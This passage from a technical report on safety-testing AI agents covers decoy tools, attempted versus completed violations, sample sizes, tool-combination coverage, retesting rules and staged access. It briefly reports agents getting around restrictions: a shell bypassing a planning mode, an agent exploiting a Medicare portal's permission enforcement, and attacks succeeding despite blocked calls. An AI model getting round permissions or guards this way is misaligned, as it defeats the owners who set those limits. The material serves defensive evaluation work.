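Hardy and colleagues also found that which tasks an agent solved probably depended more on the scaffold than on the model, even where no scaffold was better overall. This is compatible with METR's finding that commercial scaffolds did not lengthen time horizons, since an agent can solve different tasks with two scaffolds and still have the same average.

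A scaffold combines tools with prompts, memory and limits, so testing each model with each scaffold does not isolate the effect of a tool. To isolate it, the tester has to keep the rest of the scaffold fixed and give each model the task with and without the tool. Testing two tools requires four conditions (neither, each one alone, and both), because some dangers appear only when the agent has both.

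### Simulated and live tools

Most safety tests use imitation tools so that the agent can't do real harm, such as sending money to a stranger. These tools also make runs repeatable, but they may change what the agent does.

In early trials for *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026), the tools returned obvious placeholders. The stronger models noticed and stopped work, so they completed fewer tasks but also made fewer bad tool calls, which made them look safer than they were. When Anand and Chattaraj replaced the placeholders with realistic search results, files and database rows, the models carried on working.

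A language model can also simulate each tool's output. This is flexible, but the same call can return different results in different runs, which adds noise to a paired comparison. Seah and colleagues wrote their imitation tools by hand for the part of their exercise on fraud and data leaks, because they wanted to compare agents fairly across nine languages.

Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks of agent safety and concluded that the realism of the environment systematically affects how safe agents appear. They also ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the four rankings, with a score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Differences in realism cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the benchmarks also tested different kinds of risk.

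Live tools reveal problems that a simulation may leave out, such as expired logins and pages that change overnight. But a live website may change between runs, and a mistake can harm someone outside the test. A closed copy of real software, like the one Vijayvargiya and colleagues used, is a reasonable compromise. Testers can also run a sample of tasks in both the simulation and the copy. If the agent is much less safe in the copy, its good record in the simulation is weak evidence of safety.

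### Decoy tools

Testers can also add a tool that the agent has no good reason to call. Anand and Chattaraj call these canary tools. They built 12 ordinary tools for jobs such as weather reports, arithmetic and file reading, then made six faulty or unsuitable variants of each:

- a near-copy that returns old, stored data
- a version that requires a password or key the agent does not have
- a version with inflated claims about its powers
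- a restricted version whose description does not mention that it needs authorization
- a version marked with an outdated year
- a version that works for only one case, such as the weather in one city

Each variant is meant to reveal a particular weakness. When GPT-4.1 had to convert five miles to kilometres, for example, it skipped the ordinary conversion tool and chose an "advanced" one advertised as having research-grade accuracy. A standard test would record only that it chose the wrong tool.

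Eight models attempted each of 120 tasks three times: with no decoys, with the decoys chosen for that task, and with all six kinds of decoy. The table gives results for five of the models with the chosen decoys. Recovery means the agent went on to call a correct tool.

| Model | Average share of calls that went to decoys | Recovery after calling a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | 82% |
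| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 18% |

Opus 4.8's recovery figure is based on only 11 runs. But across all the models, agents that recovered completed 52% of their tasks, compared with 16% for agents that did not recover.

The six commercial models chose decoys with inflated claims more often than any other kind, in about 22% of the tasks that included one. When Anand and Chattaraj toned down the claims, GPT-4.1's rate of choosing this decoy fell from 58% to 49%, so the stronger wording accounted for only a small part of that rate.

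Adding more decoys did not always cause more errors, so a crowded tool list is not necessarily the hardest test. With all six kinds present, GPT-5.2's share of decoy calls fell from 17.8% to 11.8%, while the share for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 29% to 72%.

These decoys mostly detect poor judgment about tools rather than unsafe conduct. Using a needlessly advanced unit converter harms nobody, and an agent that believes its description has some reason to prefer it. For a safety test, the decoy should be a tool that the task gives the agent no right to use, such as one that opens salary files when the task is to convert units. Any call to it would then be an attempted violation.

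A decoy can test an agent only if the agent sees it. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI security agents, therefore checks that each trap appears in the intended part of a web page. It also logs the agent's contacts with traps and with decoy items that play no part in the real solution. Even so, a log with no contacts shows only that the agent ignored these particular traps.

### Attempted and completed violations

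The rate of completed violations is the product of two factors:

P(completed violation) = P(attempted violation) × P(it takes effect, given the attempt)

How often an agent attempts a violation depends mostly on the agent, while how often an attempt succeeds depends mostly on permissions and the agent's skill. A test that records only completed violations doesn't separate the two. Suppose a company tests two models on 200 runs each. One attempts a forbidden payment in 40 runs, and a spending limit blocks 36 of them. The other attempts one in 10 runs, but the limit is off and all 10 go through. The first model made four times as many attempts, but it looks safer by completed violations, at 2% of runs against 5%.

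Counts of attempts can also mislead, especially when a guard blocks the attempts. An agent that retries the same blocked payment ten times may have made only one bad decision, so testers should count the runs with at least one attempt as well as the total number of calls. After a block, the agent may also give up, ask the user or look for another route. Attempts counted with blocking on therefore may not show what would happen with it off, as in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank.

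A guard can block a tool call without preventing any harm. Jin and colleagues added guardrails to Claude Code and tested it on 60 attacks. The guardrails stopped several risky tool calls, but the share of successful attacks did not fall. The agent may have reached the same result another way, or the blocked calls may not have been essential to the attacks.

A useful log records the tool and arguments that the model requested, whether a rule allowed the call, what changed in the system, and what the agent did next. It should also include calls to tools that do not exist, which a scaffold that logs only the calls it carries out would miss. In the joint testing exercise, agents tried to use tools that the testers had removed. If a removed tool were a forbidden one, these attempts would be the best available evidence of what the agent would have done with it.

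The outcome of a run also needs more than two labels. For malicious requests, Seah and colleagues distinguished refusal, partial execution and complete execution of the harmful task. They set aside runs in which a technical failure made it impossible to judge the agent's conduct.

### How many runs are enough

Small tests often cannot tell a real change from chance. Suppose an agent behaves unsafely in 20% of runs without a tool and 30% with it. With n independent runs in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

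1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/n + 0.3 × 0.7/n)

With 50 runs per condition, the measured 10-point rise has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true effect could range from a 7-point fall to a 27-point rise. With 300 runs per condition, the margin shrinks to about 7 points, and the tester can be fairly confident that the tool made the agent less safe. If the true rise is 10 points, a test with 50 runs per condition would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 290 runs per condition.

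Pairing, or running each task both with and without the tool, can give a more precise estimate of the tool's effect from the same number of runs. Suppose 300 tasks are each run once each way. The agent is unsafe both times on 45 tasks, only with the tool on another 45, and only without it on 15. The unsafe rate is therefore 30% with the tool and 20% without it. Pairing reduces the margin of error on that 10-point difference from about 7 points to 5. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 60 tasks on which the outcomes differ, because the others don't show whether the tool makes unsafe behavior more or less likely.

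Repeating a few tasks many times provides less information than the number of runs suggests, because an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again. If 30 tasks are run ten times each and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent runs for predicting behaviour on new tasks. Including more kinds of task helps for a similar reason. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

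Seeing no failures in 300 independent runs cannot rule out a failure rate near 1%. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when p is 1%. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month would fail about 100 times. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

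Testing many tools also produces false alarms. If ten tools have no effect and the tester checks each one separately at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to have an effect is about 40%. A surprising result from such a search needs a fresh test of that tool alone.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Ten tools can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Since each tool can be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets. Testing every set 300 times would take 307,200 runs.

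Software testers reduce this number with pairwise coverage. They choose sets so that, for every pair of tools, at least one set includes both, at least one includes each without the other, and at least one includes neither. For ten tools, six sets are enough:

| Set | Tools the agent has |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| C | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| D | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
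| E | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |
| F | None |

Each tool appears in three of the first five sets, and no two tools appear in the same three. Any two tools therefore share at least one set, and each also appears in at least one set without the other. Both are absent from Set F. With 300 runs per set, the plan takes 1,800 runs.

A failure with set A does not show which tools caused it, because the set's six tools form 15 pairs. The tester can then remove tools from the set one at a time, while checking that the remaining tools do not take over the removed tool's job. The agent may also ignore some of its tools, so it may never use both tools of a planned pair in the same run.

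Pairwise coverage can miss dangers that require three tools. For example, tools 1, 6 and 10 never appear together in the table, so if they make up Willison's lethal trifecta, the plan never tests the most dangerous combination.

In risk-based selection, the tester sorts the tools by what they can do, then tests the combinations that could cause harm. Suppose two of the ten tools bring in outside text, three others open private data and two more can send data out. They form 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 trios that could leak private data to an attacker, and testing each trio 300 times takes 3,600 runs. Tools that can delete data or spend money also need individual tests, because they can do damage alone.

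This method depends on sorting the tools correctly, by what they can reach and not just by their names. To check the sorting, the tester can try a few sets chosen at random from the ones left over. If the agent leaks data in one of them, the tester has probably put a tool in the wrong group.

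## Testing again when a deployed agent's tools change

A test result describes one model in one tool environment. After release, the model may stay the same for months while the environment changes every week. For example, the owner might connect a calendar, a supplier might rewrite a tool's description, or an administrator might loosen a permission for an urgent job and forget to restore it. The old result is still true of the setup that was tested, but that setup is no longer in use.

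The environment can also change even if nobody modifies the agent. If a colleague starts saving payroll files in a folder that the office assistant can read, the assistant's tools and permissions stay the same, but a leak would do more harm.

Testing on fixed dates works badly when tools can change at any time. Suppose an agent uses ten MCP servers, and each has a 5% chance of changing a tool in any month. The chance that none has changed is 60% after one month and 21% after three, so the results of a yearly test would probably be out of date for most of the year. If the servers hardly ever changed, monthly tests would waste money. Testing when something changes is better, with an occasional full test to catch anything missed.

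### How fast tools are spreading

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted the public tools that agents can use through MCP. The number grew from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, doubling every two and a half months. Monthly downloads of the servers that supply these tools grew even faster, from about 80,000 to 14 million.

Stein distinguished action tools, which change something outside the agent, from tools that read data or help the agent reason. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. An agent with one of these can gain new powers without any change to its list of tools, for example if a website it already visits adds a payment page.

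The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. This 34-fold rise is about the same as for tools in general.

Downloads are only a rough guide to use because they count installations, not calls. Stein could also match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download figures. The calculation assumes that everyone who installs a server uses each of its tools equally, so a calendar server with four tools that write and one that reads would count mostly as action, even if its users only read. The shift towards action is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

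These figures also cannot show how quickly a test result becomes outdated, because Stein recorded each server's tools only once. The 5% in the example above is therefore an assumption.

### What a test report has to record

An owner can reuse a test result only after comparing the tested setup with the current one, so the report needs enough detail for that comparison.

| What to record | Why it matters |
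|---|---|
| Versions of the model and scaffold | The same model can be safer in one scaffold than in another |
| Every tool, with its version | A supplier can change a tool's code and keep its name |
| Tool descriptions, exactly as the model receives them | Wording affects which tool a model chooses, and format can affect whether it refuses |
| Permissions, and the software that enforces them | A limit inside one tool may not apply to another |
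| Network access | An open connection can carry data out |
| Accounts and data within reach | The same shell may open an empty folder or a live database |
| Budget of time, text and tool calls | An agent that runs out early may never reach the dangerous step |

The report should also explain how the scaffold chooses which tools to show the model, because "tested with MCP tools" can describe setups that produce different results. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) adds MCP tools to the OSWorld desktop tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 20.5% of the tasks when a search program picked out relevant tools for it, and 15.5% without that program.

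Software can do most of the comparison. Each time the agent starts, the scaffold can calculate a fingerprint of each tool's description and settings and check it against the report. A fingerprint is a short code that changes whenever the text does. If a fingerprint differs, the scaffold can switch that tool off until somebody has looked at it, though this will sometimes leave the owner without a tool they need. Fingerprints also miss changes that a supplier makes on its own server without changing the description, so the supplier has to announce those.

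The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to report how they ran and scored their tests and how they elicited the model's abilities, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. For an agent, one such condition might be that it gains a way to make payments. An owner could then tell, without repeating the analysis, that an earlier result no longer applies.

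### Testing with every plausible tool

The developer of a model has good reason to test it with the widest plausible set of tools, because once the model is on sale, users and attackers choose the tools and the developer may never learn which ones. If the model cannot carry out an attack with a browser, a shell and specialist software, it probably cannot do so with less. One test then covers thousands of setups, and the result still holds when somebody adds a tool that the test included.

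Public registries can help testers decide which tools an agent might plausibly gain. Stein notes that an unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. A tester watching the registries would have had four months' warning of Anthropic's tool and eight months' warning of OpenAI's.

This kind of test is supposed to give an upper limit on what the model could do, but more tools do not always make an agent more capable. GPT-4o did much worse in a simulated office once its list passed 300 tools, and three models did worse at arithmetic with a calculator than without one. The most dangerous set may therefore be a small, well-chosen one. If C(S) is the chance that the model completes a harmful task with the set of tools S, testers need

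maximum of C(S) over all plausible sets S

and C(all tools) may be lower than that. They should at least add a few small sets that a competent attacker would pick. Even then, the limit doesn't cover tools that nobody has invented yet.

As models improve, tests also more often show that a model could do the harmful thing, which doesn't tell an owner how likely it is to do it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

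### Testing the setup in use

An office that uses one AI assistant needs to know how often that assistant, with its own instructions and permissions, will send a file to the wrong person. The office learns little about this from a test with laboratory software. Only a test of the deployed setup can estimate the rate, because the assistant's behavior depends on details that a general test leaves out, such as a safety reminder in the prompt.

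The estimate applies only to the setup that the office tested, and it may miss what the agent could do by adding tools itself. An assistant with a shell can install unlisted programs, but it may never try to during a few hundred ordinary requests. If the testers count only completed violations, they can also miss violations that the agent repeatedly attempts but a permission restriction blocks. Those attempts could succeed once someone lifts the restriction.

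Signatories of the EU Code must run tests that bring out at least as much ability as the relevant misusers could. The tests must also match the expected conditions of use, including equivalent tools or scaffolding. Requiring both is sensible for developers. Most owners could not afford the first, broader kind of test, so they have to rely on the developer's and focus their own testing on the setup they run.

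### Inability and permissions

Suppose the office assistant's owner argues that the assistant can't lose the firm's money because it is unable to use the bank's website, having failed all 50 attempts in a test. If the owner then adds a payment tool, the assistant no longer has to navigate the website, so the 50 failures are no longer evidence that the money is safe.

Another owner relies on a permission at the bank, which rejects any payment over $50 made with the assistant's login. The bank will keep rejecting these payments even if the assistant gets a payment tool, a better browser or a better model, because it checks every payment however it arrives.

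The limit would be much weaker if it were built into the first payment tool, because the agent could bypass it by using a second payment tool. OpenCode's planning mode had this flaw because it left the agent with a shell, which the agent could use to get around the mode's restrictions.

An owner who relies on permissions to limit an agent has to check whether a new tool lets the agent do anything the rules don't cover. Reading the settings and making a few trial calls may be enough. If the owner is instead relying on the agent being unable to do something, they have to test its abilities again after adding the tool.

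Permissions can fail as well. Even with a limit on each payment, an assistant could make 100 payments of $50, so the bank also needs a daily limit. A tool might let the agent change its own permissions. A capable agent may find a weakness in the software that enforces its permissions, as one of OpenAI's agents did in Australia's Medicare portal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that AI systems with extensive access will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. At first this case may rest mainly on what the systems cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to also draw on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the systems' tendencies.

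### When the rules require a new assessment

A new tool can trigger a new assessment under the EU Code, but only if its effect is material. A provider must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The European Commission gives "access to additional tools" as an example of how a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances might change materially. A tool for controlling industrial equipment might well qualify, but a weather lookup is very unlikely to. A provider that deliberately changes a model must complete the full risk assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

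Smaller changes also matter, but less urgently. Providers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. One exemption applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. Because this exemption does not specify material changes, even a minor new tool rules it out if the text is read literally, although other exemptions may still apply. Between full assessments, providers run lighter tests at trigger points they define, which can include changes in affordances.

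The Code applies to few companies. The experts who led the drafting say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations. The chapter covers models, not the systems that others build with them, so an office that connects a new MCP server to its assistant has no duties under it. The model's provider may have to respond if the ways people use its model change materially, but only after it learns of the change.

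Companies' frontier AI safety policies are mostly about what models can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies, and METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied for its original review. A new tool doesn't fit this approach well, because it changes what an agent can do without changing the model.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, a new tool alone does not require a new risk analysis. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A model used only inside the company requires an analysis if its risks of serious misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models. Wider access could plausibly raise those risks enough,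 and Anthropic would then have 30 days to publish the analysis. If Anthropic relaxes a restriction described in a Risk Report, it must report any noteworthy change, usually in the next report.

Anthropic's policy once required comprehensive tests every three months, which pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. In 2024, Anthropic therefore extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements.

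OpenAI's triggers are harder to pin down because the company has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The April 2025 version covered significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, such as major new features, if they meant its earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. A powerful new tool could meet that condition by itself, but a minor one would not. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting the framework and tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions in its research systems. The new version may treat new tools differently.

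### Widening access in stages

No retest will find every problem, so an owner can limit the damage by introducing a powerful tool gradually. The EU Code includes staged access among its examples of safety measures, with providers opening a model to more users as monitoring results come in. The same approach works for a single tool. The office assistant could gain the ability to send email in four stages:

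1. It writes drafts, and the owner sends them.
2. It sends messages to colleagues.
3. It also writes to people already in the owner's address book.
4. It writes to anyone.

The owner should decide in advance what will stop the process, because excusing a failure is tempting once the tool has become useful. One rule might return the assistant to writing drafts if a confidential file reaches the wrong person. Another might pause the tool at the second attempted violation within 200 messages. If attempts are independent, this second rule will pause the tool 91% of the time for an assistant that attempts a violation in 2% of messages, and less than 2% of the time for one with a rate of 0.1%. But an assistant with a rate of 0.5% will finish the 200 messages without a pause about three times in four, so the owner needs a longer trial before letting it write to strangers.

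Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, and it should include blocked calls. A month without incidents is weak evidence that the agent resists prompt injection, because there may have been no attacks. The owner can test this by planting harmless attacks in the inbox. Monitoring also detects a deleted archive or a large payment too late to prevent it, so tools that can do such things need firm limits from the first day.

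### Which changes need which test

A full retest of the office assistant repeats the whole safety test, including the tests of dangerous tool combinations. A short retest reruns a fixed sample of tasks and adds a few aimed at the change. The table applies only if the owner tested the assistant properly before each change.

| Change | Retest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier speeds up the email search, with the same description, results and permissions | None | Nothing that the assistant sees or can do has changed |
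| The supplier rewrites the description of the email search | Short | The assistant may choose tools differently |
| The owner adds a read-only calendar to the email assistant | Short, with instructions planted in invitations | Outsiders can write invitations, but they could already write to the inbox |
| The owner adds a browser that opens any address | Full | The assistant can now send private data out |
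| The owner lets the assistant draft emails but not send them | Short | The owner must check that no other tool can send the drafts |
| The owner lets the assistant send email to anyone | Full, then staged access | It can now write to strangers in the owner's name |
| The owner adds a shell | Full | It can now delete files and run programs |
| A colleague puts payroll files in a folder the assistant can read | Short, aimed at that folder | A leak is no more likely than before but would do more harm |
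| The owner replaces the model and keeps the tools | Full | The earlier results describe another model |

A change needs a full retest if it completes a path for leaking data, allows an irreversible action, removes a limit or replaces the model. If it affects only what the agent reads or how it chooses tools, a short test is usually enough. A short test of 50 runs can detect a serious breakdown but will usually miss a 10-point rise in unsafe behaviour.

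When a tool is added, the tester can reuse earlier results and test mainly the combinations that include the new tool. In the earlier example of ten tools, two brought in outside text, three opened private data and two could send data out, which made 12 dangerous trios. Another tool for sending data adds 2 × 3 = 6 trios. At 300 runs each, testing only these takes 1,800 runs, compared with 5,400 for all 18. The tester should also rerun a few of the old trios, because the new tool's description is now in the prompt and may affect how the agent uses the other tools.

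Small changes can also add up. Ten reworded tool descriptions may each pass a short test but together make the assistant behave quite differently. The owner should compare the assistant with its last fully tested version, not last week's. The owner should also run a full test after a set number of small changes or after six months, whichever comes first.
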